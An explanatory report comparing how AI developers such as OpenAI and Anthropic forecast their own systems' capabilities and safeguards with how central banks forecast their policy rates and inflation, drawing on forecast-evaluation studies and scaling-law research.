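# When AI developers forecast the capabilities and safety of their own systems

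## What do AI developers forecast about their own systems, and why compare them with central banks?

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that by September 2026 it aimed to have an AI "research intern", a system that could speed up the work of its own researchers (OpenAI, 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the company had missed goals "miserably" before. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the goal met, by the company's own measurements.

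The target is an example of a self-forecast, a published prediction about something the forecaster wholly or partly controls. In this report, "developers" means the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They publish predictions about models they have not yet built, when those models will become dangerous in particular ways, and how well their safeguards will work. Outsiders have few other sources of information. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies themselves.

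An AI developer knows more about its systems than its readers do, can partly make its own forecasts come true, and gains or loses depending on what those readers believe. Central banks have made forecasts under the same conditions for decades, and economists have measured how well they do it. No comparable body of evidence exists for developers, which is the main reason to use the evidence on central banks.

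### Four kinds of self-forecast

Some self-forecasts extrapolate from scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and giving them more data and computing power. Performance tends to improve along fairly regular curves as those inputs grow, so a developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their results and predict how well a large model will perform before building it. Looser forecasts predict improvement without giving a figure. In the 2025 livestream, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that current models could do tasks that take people about five hours. He expected that span to grow rapidly, partly through scaling and especially through letting models compute for longer on each problem.

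A dated capability milestone names an ability and a time. OpenAI's research intern was one, and its next is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic has made a less firm dated statement, which hardly any outcome could prove wrong. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which Anthropic grades its own progress, calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that the company's systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

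Developers also warn that a capability threshold is near. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers further duties under a developer's safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 11 other companies that had since adopted something similar.

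One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also meet the threshold if it came to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend looked likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if more computing power and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

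In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Because the rule includes the words "or expect", a forecast can trigger the threshold even if no model has done anything new.

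The remaining kind of forecast concerns future safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of having an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions) by January 2027. The method was to at least match the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* archives goals like this one with their target dates and outcomes. The company's policy describes them as "not hard commitments". Economists call a statement that only predicts Delphic guidance and one that binds Odyssean guidance.

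### What a central bank does

A central bank manages a country's money, and in ordinary times its main tool is the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that it sets. When the bank raises the rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and after a year or two prices rise more slowly. Cutting the rate has the opposite effect. Many central banks have an inflation target, a published goal for how fast consumer prices should rise, often 2% a year. Because the policy rate affects inflation with a delay, the bank has to set it based on a forecast of inflation.

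Forward guidance is what a central bank says in public about its likely future policy. It can be a vague sentence about keeping rates low for some time, or a rate path, which is the bank's quarter-by-quarter forecast of its own policy rate. Central banks give this guidance because long-term borrowing costs depend on where people think the policy rate will go. If lenders believe a statement about next year's rate, the cost of a fixed-rate mortgage changes today.

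New Zealand's central bank publishes such paths, and twice in 2024 it departed from them within months. In May its path implied a slightly better than even chance that its next move would be a rate increase that year. In August it cut the rate by a quarter of a percentage point and published a new path consistent with further quarter-point cuts in October and November. In October it cut by half a point. *Central bank policy communications*, a post on Croaking Cassandra, a blog long sceptical of published rate forecasts, argues that little in the economy had changed over those months and that the bank had misread how far inflation was already falling.

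### Degrees of control

The New Zealand case is useful because the bank had complete control over the rate it was forecasting. But the bank sets that rate in response to the economy, so an error about the economy became an error about its own behaviour. The bank should know better than outsiders how it will respond to a given set of data (its reaction function). That knowledge only helps if it also has the data roughly right.

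A central bank has less direct control over inflation than over its policy rate. The policy rate affects inflation, but so do wages, taxes, harvests and the exchange rate. The bank has almost no control over the world price of oil, although a jump in that price adds to inflation and may force the bank to depart from its rate path.

A developer's forecasts can be sorted in the same way. The company decides for itself whether to start a training run, release a model, finish a report or move staff to security. It has partial control over a new model's capabilities, because it chooses the data, methods and computing power but has to test the model to find out what it can do. It has no control over what rivals release or what attackers invent. The research intern belongs in the middle group, as do most of the things outsiders would like to know about.

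Anthropic's statements of confidence follow this order. It was "highly confident" that it would complete an internal report on data retention. It claimed only "moderate confidence" for the jailbreak-finding method, because that was a research problem and progress might be hard to predict. It promises to keep its existing protections rigorous but says it cannot guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. This pattern is sensible, but a few statements from one company are weak evidence about the industry.

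Forecasts about safeguards need particular care because they often combine two claims that the developer controls to different degrees. Whether a safeguard is in place by a given date depends mostly on the developer's effort, while whether it works depends mostly on what other people do. A developer can also miss the date for reasons unrelated to ability. In May 2026, Anthropic moved one security deadline from mid-May to the end of September because it had decided to put the resources into other security work.

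### The comparison, feature by feature

| | Central bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Staff analysis, and a better idea than outsiders of how it will respond to new data | Unreleased models, internal test results, research plans |
| Control | Full over the policy rate, partial over inflation, none over oil prices | Full over training runs and releases, partial over capabilities and safeguards, none over rivals or attackers |
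| Stake in being believed | Guidance works only if it moves expectations | Investors, customers, recruits and regulators all act on what they expect from its models |
| Ability to revise | New forecasts every few months, with the old ones on record | At any time, and the developer can also redefine the target |
| Who grades | A statistics office publishes inflation; markets, legislators and economists compare it with the forecast | Mostly the developer, plus a few outside evaluators to whom it grants access |

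Developers probably have a larger advantage in private information than central banks do. A central bank and its critics study largely the same official data, so much of the bank's advantage lies in knowing its own intentions, whereas a developer also has access to its unreleased model. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had unusually deep access to company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Zinner, the material METR could not share included forecasts of how future models would score.

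Grading is the other row where the two columns differ substantially. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outsiders also grade the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, the company's periodic public assessment of the risks from its models, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. But most outside grading examines present risk or conduct. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for instance, grades companies on their safety practices, not on whether their predictions came true.

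### Where the comparison weakens

A central bank has no competitor in setting its policy rate, but an AI developer that keeps a burdensome promise may lose its lead to a company that never made one. Anthropic gave this reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, when, as Williams and Freund describe, it dropped a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. When following their own guidance is burdensome and rivals are close behind, developers will probably do so less reliably than central banks. Competition also gives developers a reason to withhold information. Anthropic described its redactions of METR's findings as a way to avoid helping other developers. Without seeing how a forecast was made, outsiders can rarely tell whether it missed because of bad data or bad judgement.

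AI developers, unlike central banks, can raise money on the strength of their forecasts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered about 801 million of the company's own shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or $56 billion to $62.5 billion in all. A company that raises money on its forecasts has a reason to overstate its progress, at least on useful capabilities. It can have the opposite incentive on dangerous ones. Anthropic argued that its old policy had discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because crossing one would have brought costly safeguards or even a pause. We therefore cannot assume that AI developers' forecasts are biased by the same amount or in the same direction as central banks' forecasts, and it would be a mistake to apply a single discount to all four kinds of self-forecast.

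A central bank also has a legal mandate, so an outsider who sees inflation well above target can guess the bank's next move even if the bank says nothing. AI developers have no goal that definite. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. A board could defend either speeding up development or stopping it as an honest attempt at that balance. Evidence that guidance works because the public understands a central bank's goal should therefore count for little when judging developers' forecasts.

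Developers often choose both their target and how to measure it, whereas even central banks that set their own inflation target do not choose how the statistics office measures prices. In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI described interns that could "meaningfully accelerate" its researchers. In its 2026 announcement, it described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could carry out such tasks without meaningfully accelerating OpenAI's researchers. A developer's hit rate is therefore not equivalent to a bank's average forecast error, and treating it as equivalent will tend to make the developer's forecasts look better than they are.

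The record is also short. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and its Roadmap dates only from February 2026. Too few forecasts have been settled to distinguish skill from luck. The evidence on central banks therefore has to serve as a starting estimate, and a handful of correct or incorrect forecasts by developers should change that estimate only a little.

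The lack of official statistics may be the most serious difference. No public office measures AI capability as statisticians measure consumer prices, and people with good access can disagree about what has already happened. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration of its progress at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public assessment of October that Anthropic had crossed it by then. An economist can compare a central bank's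 forecast with a figure that both accept, but the figure for a developer may itself be an estimate, and a gap as small as the one between 1.97 and 2 cannot settle whether the forecast was right.

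## How well do central banks forecast the things they control?

Central banks forecast their own policy rates very well up to about three months ahead, but their forecasts a year ahead have often been worth very little. These are about the purest self-forecasts there are, because the bank decides the outcome, which is public and undisputed. If control made forecasters accurate, they ought to be some of the best forecasts in economics.

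### The New Zealand test

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand was the first central bank to publish a rate path, in early 2000. *Interest Rate Forecasts* (Goodhart and Lim, 2011) compared the 28 quarterly paths the bank published up to the end of 2006 with the actual rates. The paths are for the 90-day rate, which the bank's decisions largely determine. The task looked easy because central banks tend to move rates in a series of small steps in one direction, pause, and then move them in small steps the other way.

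The bank still made some large mistakes. Late in 2000 the rate was 6.67%, and the bank expected 7.26% a year later. The rate fell to 4.97%. One bad year could be bad luck, so Goodhart and Lim turned to a standard test that the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz set out in 1969. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression fits a straight line through a set of past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = α + β × forecast + error

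If α = 0 and β = 1, the line reduces to "outcome = forecast + error". Outcomes then average 5% when the forecast is 5% and 7% when it is 7%, so the forecasts need no correction. If β is below 1, the forecasts move more than the outcomes do on average. If β is 0, the forecast contains no information about the outcome, and α is the average outcome.

If a bank forecasts rates of 3, 4, 5 and 6% for four successive years and the actual rates are 4, 4, 5 and 5%, both average 4.5%, so checking the average error would reveal no problem. The forecasts' distances from 4.5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the outcomes' distances are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding the products gives 2. Dividing that by the sum of the squared forecast distances, which is 5, gives β = 0.4, so α = 4.5 − 0.4 × 4.5 = 2.7. If the bank forecasts 6% for the next year, a reader should therefore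 expect 2.7 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.1%.

Passing the test does not make a forecast useful, because the errors around the line can still be huge. For that one looks at R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the line accounts for (0.8 in the example). Goodhart and Lim ran the regression on the level of the rate and also on its change from one quarter to the next, with these results:

| Quarters ahead | New Zealand bank, level: β (R²) | New Zealand bank, quarterly change: β (R²) | British investors, quarterly change: β (R²) |
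|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 (0.88) | 1.30 (0.43) | 0.94 (0.51) |
| 2 | 0.93 (0.65) | −0.04 (0.00) | 0.87 (0.25) |
| 3 | 0.74 (0.39) | −0.68 (0.03) | 0.65 (0.15) |
| 4 | 0.40 (0.11) | −1.29 (0.07) | 0.43 (0.05) |
| 5 | 0.09 (0.00) | −1.30 (0.08) | 0.53 (0.06) |

The level column overstates the bank's skill, because interest rates move slowly and a good forecast for next quarter stays roughly right for a while. The column of quarterly changes removes this effect, and it shows no forecasting ability beyond the first quarter. Even in levels, little ability remains by the fifth quarter, when α is 5.71 and β is 0.09. At that distance, a reader should have expected a rate of 6.16% when the bank forecast 5%, and only 6.34% when it forecast 7%. Goodhart and Lim called the forecasts excellent for the next quarter, reasonable for the one after and useless from then on.

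Twenty-eight forecasts is a small sample, and the forecasts are not independent. Neighbouring ones cover many of the same months, so one surprise, such as the fall in rates during 2001, makes several of them wrong at once. But the result fits earlier American research, which found that investors could predict the Federal Reserve's rate about two quarters ahead but no further.

The last column of the table shows forecasts by people who had no control over the rate they were forecasting. The Bank of England did not publish a rate path in those years, so Goodhart and Lim inferred investors' expectations from the prices of short-dated British government debt between 1992 and 2004. Both sets of forecasts did well over the next quarter. Over the second quarter, British investors could still predict the change in rates, but the New Zealand central bank could not. The comparison is loose because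 the countries and years differ, and it slightly favours the investors because Goodhart and Lim picked the more accurate of two market measures. Still, if running the central bank were a large advantage in forecasting rates six months or a year ahead, the comparison should have shown some sign of it.

### Too low on the way up, too high on the way down

The New Zealand bank's forecasts tended to be too low when rates were rising and too high when rates were falling. In forecasts with no turning point before the outcome, Goodhart and Lim found that the rate a year out was on average 0.56 percentage points above the forecast in rising phases and 1.53 points below it in falling ones. British investors made the same kind of mistake. Because these errors have opposite signs, a test that pools rising and falling years can miss them.

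Competent forecasters can produce this pattern. They can see which way rates are heading but not when the run will end, so they allow for the chance that it ends soon. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the rate keeps rising and gains a percentage point over the next year, and a 30% chance that it turns and loses a point. The average outcome is a rise of 0.4 points (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1). A bank that forecasts this average will be 0.6 points too low seven times in ten and 1.4 points too high the other three times, so its errors will average zero.

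Outsiders therefore cannot simply add half a point to every forecast made while rates are rising. Goodhart and Lim sorted the years into phases with hindsight, but a reader at the time does not know whether a phase will last. The same problem seems to apply to AI. A developer that gives some weight to a slowdown will forecast too low in every year that progress keeps its pace, so a run of low forecasts is not much evidence that the next one will also be too low.

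Goodhart and Lim recommended that central banks publish a real forecast for the first six months and then use a formula, such as assuming no change, unless they have a particular reason for confidence.

### Sweden and the United States

The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, has published a path for its policy rate since 2007, which it has described as "a forecast, not a promise". The Swedish record allows a fairer comparison with investors, because both were forecasting the same rate in the same years. *A forecast evaluation of the Riksbank's policy‐rate projections* (Nordström, 2020) found that between 2007 and 2019 the bank's path was less accurate than a forecast inferred from market prices. Most of the gap came from 2010 to 2014, when the bank arguably "leaned against the wind", keeping rates higher than inflation alone would call for in order to restrain borrowing.

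The Riksbank's own reviews broadly agree. In 2017 it reported that its forecasts of its policy rate over the previous ten years had been among the least accurate of those it compared. Its forecasts of the rate for 2012 to 2021 were also less accurate than others', although it noted that the differences between forecasters were generally small. It also found that forecasters as a group had overestimated the rate between 2007 and 2017. Most of the error therefore came from a fall in interest rates that forecasters in general failed to predict, but the Riksbank did slightly worse than the rest even though it set the rate.

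The Riksbank's forecasts of its own rate were so poor three years ahead, the furthest the path went, that *The Rise and Gradual Fall of Forward Guidance in Sweden 2007-2018* concluded the bank could not forecast the rate "with any reasonable accuracy". In *Good experiences of the repo-rate path*, the Riksbank argued that the path helped it design policy and explain decisions, and that the financial crisis and falling global rates had made accurate forecasts hard for every central bank. A path can show how a bank is thinking today and still be a poor guide to where rates will be in three years.

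The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, publishes looser projections. Four times a year since 2012, each of its policymakers, 19 at full strength, has marked the interest rate they think appropriate at the end of the current year and the next few. These marks appear on a chart called the dot plot, and most readers look at the median dot. The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, warns that the projections are neither a committee plan nor a decision on future policy. So when the median turns out to be wrong, no one has broken a promise.

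Some forecasts have missed by several percentage points. In the Fed's projections of March 2021, the median policymaker expected its interest rate to be 0.1% at the end of 2023, which meant no increase for almost three years. By December 2021, the median for the same date had risen to 1.6%. The Fed ended 2023 with its rate between 5.25% and 5.5%. Most of the policymakers who later voted for the increases had contributed to the March projections.

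In 2026 the Fed began to reconsider the dot plot. Its new chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to submit a projection at the June meeting, so the chart had 18 dots instead of 19. He also set up a review of the Fed's communications, including the dot plot, and "wouldn't be surprised" to see a new framework by the end of the year, according to *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026). Warsh has long complained that such guidance locks policymakers in, but he joked that his colleagues had filled in their June projections using a pencil with a big eraser. The format did not change. *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes a September dot plot that again lacked the chair's dot. In mid-November the economist Martin Barnes, a guest writer in *The Fed* (Kotok, 2026), was still guessing what the review and four related task forces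 would conclude.

The median projection can also change quickly. The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) reports that the median interest rate projection for the end of 2026 rose from 3.4% in March to 3.8% in June, with only half a year left. Over the same three months, policymakers raised their inflation projection for the end of the year from 2.7% to 3.6%, which Saphir connects with the rise in prices since the start of the war with Iran.

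### Why control does not bring accuracy

A bank that misjudges the economy also misjudges its own interest rate, as New Zealand's reversal in 2024 showed, and the second error can be larger. Imagine a bank that follows a fixed rule. It sets its rate at 4% when inflation is on its 2% target, and adds 1.5 points for every point of inflation above that. It expects inflation of 2% in two years, so it publishes a forecast of 4% for its rate. Inflation turns out to be 4%, so the bank sets its rate at 7%. Its inflation forecast was off by two points and its rate forecast by three, even though it knew its own rule perfectly.

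This also explains why forecasts for the first quarter are so accurate. The economy usually does not change much in three months, and the bank already has most of the data it will use, so knowing its own rule is nearly all it needs. Over two years, economic surprises matter more than the rule. The rule can also change. If the Riksbank did start to give more weight to household borrowing after 2010, a forecaster who relied on its earlier behaviour would have gone wrong even with perfect knowledge of inflation.

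A central bank could make its rate forecasts come true by ignoring whatever happened after it published them, but it would do its job terribly. Any pull that an old forecast has on later decisions (forecast adherence) was too weak to keep the Fed's rate near zero in 2022, and most people would say that was a good thing. So a large miss on an outcome the forecaster fully controls does not by itself show bad faith or bad judgement. Judging the miss requires knowing what happened after the forecast and whether the forecaster responded sensibly.

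AI developers are in the same position when they forecast their own decisions. Whether a company releases a model next month depends mainly on things it already knows, but a release in two years depends on test results it has not seen and rivals' models that do not exist yet. I would not apply the six-month figure to AI developers, though, because it reflects how often economies surprise central banks. AI has been changing faster than economies do, so a developer's plans could easily stop being a useful guide sooner.

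### Forecasts that assume the forecaster will succeed

A further problem with forecasts of inflation, which a central bank controls only in part, is that they may simply match the bank's target. Banks generally set policy so that inflation will be back on target in about two years. A bank with a 2% target that forecast 3% for that date would be admitting that its policy was wrong, and would presumably change the policy until the forecast was 2%. *A snapshot of Central Bank (two-year) forecasting* (Goodhart and Pradhan, 2025) finds that two-year forecasts at the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Fed mostly do match the target. The 2023 working version puts the Bank of England's average two-year forecast at 2.01% from 1997 to the 2008 financial crisis and at 2.00% from 2011 to 2019.

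The Mincer–Zarnowitz test doesn't work when the forecast hardly changes. If the bank forecasts 2% every time and inflation averages 2%, the data fit α = 0 with β = 1, α = 2 with β = 0, and α = 1 with β = 0.5 equally well, so the record can't show whether the forecast is perfect or contains no information. R² doesn't help either, because a bank that always succeeded in bringing inflation back to target would always forecast the target. Later shocks would scatter outcomes around that forecast, and R² would be zero.

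Goodhart and Pradhan therefore used rougher tests. They counted it as a failure if inflation ended up more than two points away from the forecast, or if a gap of more than one point did not start to close within two or three quarters. They also ran the regression without α, which leaves only one coefficient. A coefficient above 1 means that inflation was higher than forecast over the period, and one below 1 means that it was lower.

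| Forecasts made in | Bank of England | ECB | Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of inflation targeting to autumn 2008 | 1.04 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Late 2008 to 2010 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 2011 to 2019 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The ECB's column is the clearest. Before 2008, inflation in the euro area ran slightly above 2%, and the bank kept forecasting a return to about 1.7% that never came. After 2010, inflation averaged just under 1%, and the bank kept forecasting a recovery to about 1.6%. Both times the bank expected inflation to move towards its goal, but inflation stayed where it was. The ECB's coefficient for the whole period to 2019 is 1.08, which looks fine because long runs of error in opposite directions offset each other, as they did with New Zealand's interest rates.

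In ordinary times the gaps between forecast and outcome were small, averaging under 0.9 points at all three banks between 2011 and 2019. They were much larger in crises. In the third quarter of 2009 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be 1.4% two years later, and it was 4.1%. In the third quarter of 2020 the Bank forecast 2.0% for 2022, and the outcome was 8.8%. The ECB forecast 1.5% against an outcome of 9.3%, and the Fed forecast 2.1% against 6.3%. Nobody could have foreseen some of the causes, above all the war in Ukraine, and Goodhart and Pradhan avoid the word "error" for that reason. But they also think the banks underestimated how strongly economies would recover with so much government and central bank support.

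Goodhart and Pradhan don't think the banks were misleading people in the calmer years. They argue that hundreds of experts in several countries worked on these forecasts over decades, so a deliberate deception would have leaked. Goodhart had also sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee and saw no sign of deception. An insider's word is not conclusive, but the leak argument is a decent one, though it is weaker for a company with a small forecasting team and confidentiality agreements. Their preferred explanation is that central bankers wrongly assumed households and firms believed in the inflation target and would set wages and prices accordingly. In practice, people pay more attention to what they have recently paid for food and fuel. The banks also missed slow-moving forces that were holding inflation down.

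So a forecast can be sincere and still be biased by the assumption that the forecaster's own efforts will work. I find this the most useful result in the literature for judging what developers publish about safeguards. A company that expects its protections to be adequate when its next model arrives is in much the same position as a central bank that expects 2% inflation. Either would have to change its plans if it expected anything else, so its forecast mainly reflects those plans.

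Forecasts are more informative when they depart from the target. During the financial crisis, the Bank of England's two-year inflation forecasts fell to an average of 1.2%. They were much too low, but they showed that the bank doubted its tools could return inflation to target. In the 2010s, the ECB forecast inflation of about 1.6%, below its stated aim of "close to, but below, 2%". Goodhart and Pradhan suspect that the ECB's forecasters doubted they could reach the target with interest rates already near their floor, a doubt that proved largely right.

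### What the Fed's staff knew

None of this means that central banks know nothing special. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Christina and David Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*. Before each policy meeting the Fed's staff prepare a detailed forecast, which the Fed keeps secret for about five years. The Romers compared those forecasts, up to 1991, with the ones that commercial forecasters were making at the same time. Their method was a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression with two forecasts in it, so that each competes to explain the outcome:

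inflation = α + β₁ × Fed staff forecast + β₂ × commercial forecast + error

The weight on the staff forecast was close to 1 and the weight on the commercial forecast was close to 0, so someone with access to both would have done well to rely on the staff forecast alone.

The Romers thought the staff's advantage probably came from the Fed putting far more people and effort into forecasting than any commercial firm could afford. They did not think it came from knowing what the Fed was about to do, because policy takes a long time to affect inflation and the staff were already ahead at short horizons, where inside knowledge of the next rate decision could hardly help.

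The Fed staff's advantage over private forecasters then shrank. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (Antonello D'Agostino and Karl Whelan, 2008) repeated the comparison for 1992 to 2001 and found that the staff were still ahead only on inflation, and only at very short horizons. *Are the Fed's inflation forecasts still superior to the private sector's?* (Edward Gamber and Julie Smith, 2009) also found a much narrower gap, particularly after 1994, when the Fed began to announce its rate decisions. Private forecasters may have learned from these announcements, or inflation may have become so steady that no forecaster could do much better than another. In 2026 Barnes, in Kotok, wrote that the Fed's forecasts "rarely differ from the general consensus view", but that is an opinion about the policymakers' published projections, not a test of the staff's forecasts.

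A developer may have a larger information advantage over outsiders than the Fed staff ever had. But the Romers compared the staff's forecasts with other forecasts, and a forecast can be better than the others and still be badly wrong. A developer could know far more than any outsider about its next model and have little idea what it will be building two years from now.

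## How much can a developer predict about a model before training it?

Before training a large model, a developer can predict its training loss very accurately. Forecasts of the model's benchmark scores are less reliable, and forecasts of what people will manage to do with it are less reliable still.

### Training loss and the scaling law

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a large amount of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a 10% chance would have a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3.

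As a developer spends more compute on training, meaning more arithmetic operations, the loss tends to fall along a regular curve:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−α)

Here C is the training compute. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The rest of the loss equals a when C is 1, and α sets how fast it shrinks. With L∞ = 1.5, a = 2 and α = 0.1, the curve gives these values:

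| Compute C | Reducible part, 2C^(−0.1) | Loss L(C) | Typical probability of the correct token, e^(−L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3% |
| 100 | 1.26 | 2.76 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 14% |

A developer fits the constants to its small models' losses, then enters the compute of the planned run to predict its loss. Small errors in the constants change the prediction only slightly. For example, if α were really 0.09, the loss at C = 10,000 would be 2.37 instead of 2.30.

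OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known example. OpenAI fitted a curve of this kind to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code that it had kept out of training.

OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. Most of the predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

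The GPT-4 Technical Report gives Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, as an example of what remained hard to predict. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from those models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs. It did not disclose how much compute it had used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not redo its forecast for the model.

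*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast benchmark scores from training compute in two steps. Meta first related training compute to the probability that its small models assigned to the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the share of questions answered correctly, with its older Llama 2 models added to the data. The largest of the small models took 10²² operations to train, and the final model took 3,800 times as many. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low.

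Both companies published these forecasts together with the results, and Meta showed the result for only one benchmark. A developer is more likely to publish a forecast that worked, so the two examples probably make the method look better than it is.

### Why a good loss forecast can miss abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared the ranking with their scores on six hard tests. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

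All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a maths problem takes 20 steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Because the score stays near zero before it rises sharply, a developer whose small models all score near zero has no trend to extend.

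Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes to the probability a model places on the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct option 30% will pick it if the other 70% is split evenly among three wrong options, but not if one of them gets 40%. A forecast of the correct answer's probability is therefore not enough to predict the score.

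A scaling law also describes models trained in a particular way. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that, because of this later training, models with similar compute perform very differently. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A curve fitted before a developer adopts a new training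 method cannot show which skills the method will improve.

Finally, performance depends on how people use the finished model. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and a program can recognise a correct solution, then allowing 20 independent attempts raises the success rate to 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Letting a model reason for longer or giving it a search engine can also raise its performance without changing its training loss. Researchers have begun to include such factors in their formulas. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), for example, models performance as a function of both training compute and the amount of text supplied with the question. But a developer still has to guess what tools and budgets its customers will use.

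### How large the errors are

Researchers disagree about how well benchmark scores can be forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On the others it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Changing the text used to measure loss could also change which training data looked better.

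Apple researchers Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted benchmark accuracy directly to compute, without using loss, arguing that two-step methods like Meta's compound the errors of each step. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used for the fit. The error averaged 2 percentage points across 12 benchmarks and was largest, at 5.6 points, on a set of school maths problems.

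The two results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple kept the model design, the data mixture and the ratio of data to model size fixed, and they excluded from the fit any result within five points of random guessing. Lourie and colleagues showed how much can change when those choices vary. A developer's situation is closer to the Apple experiment if it scales up a familiar recipe, and closer to Lourie's if it changes the recipe between generations.

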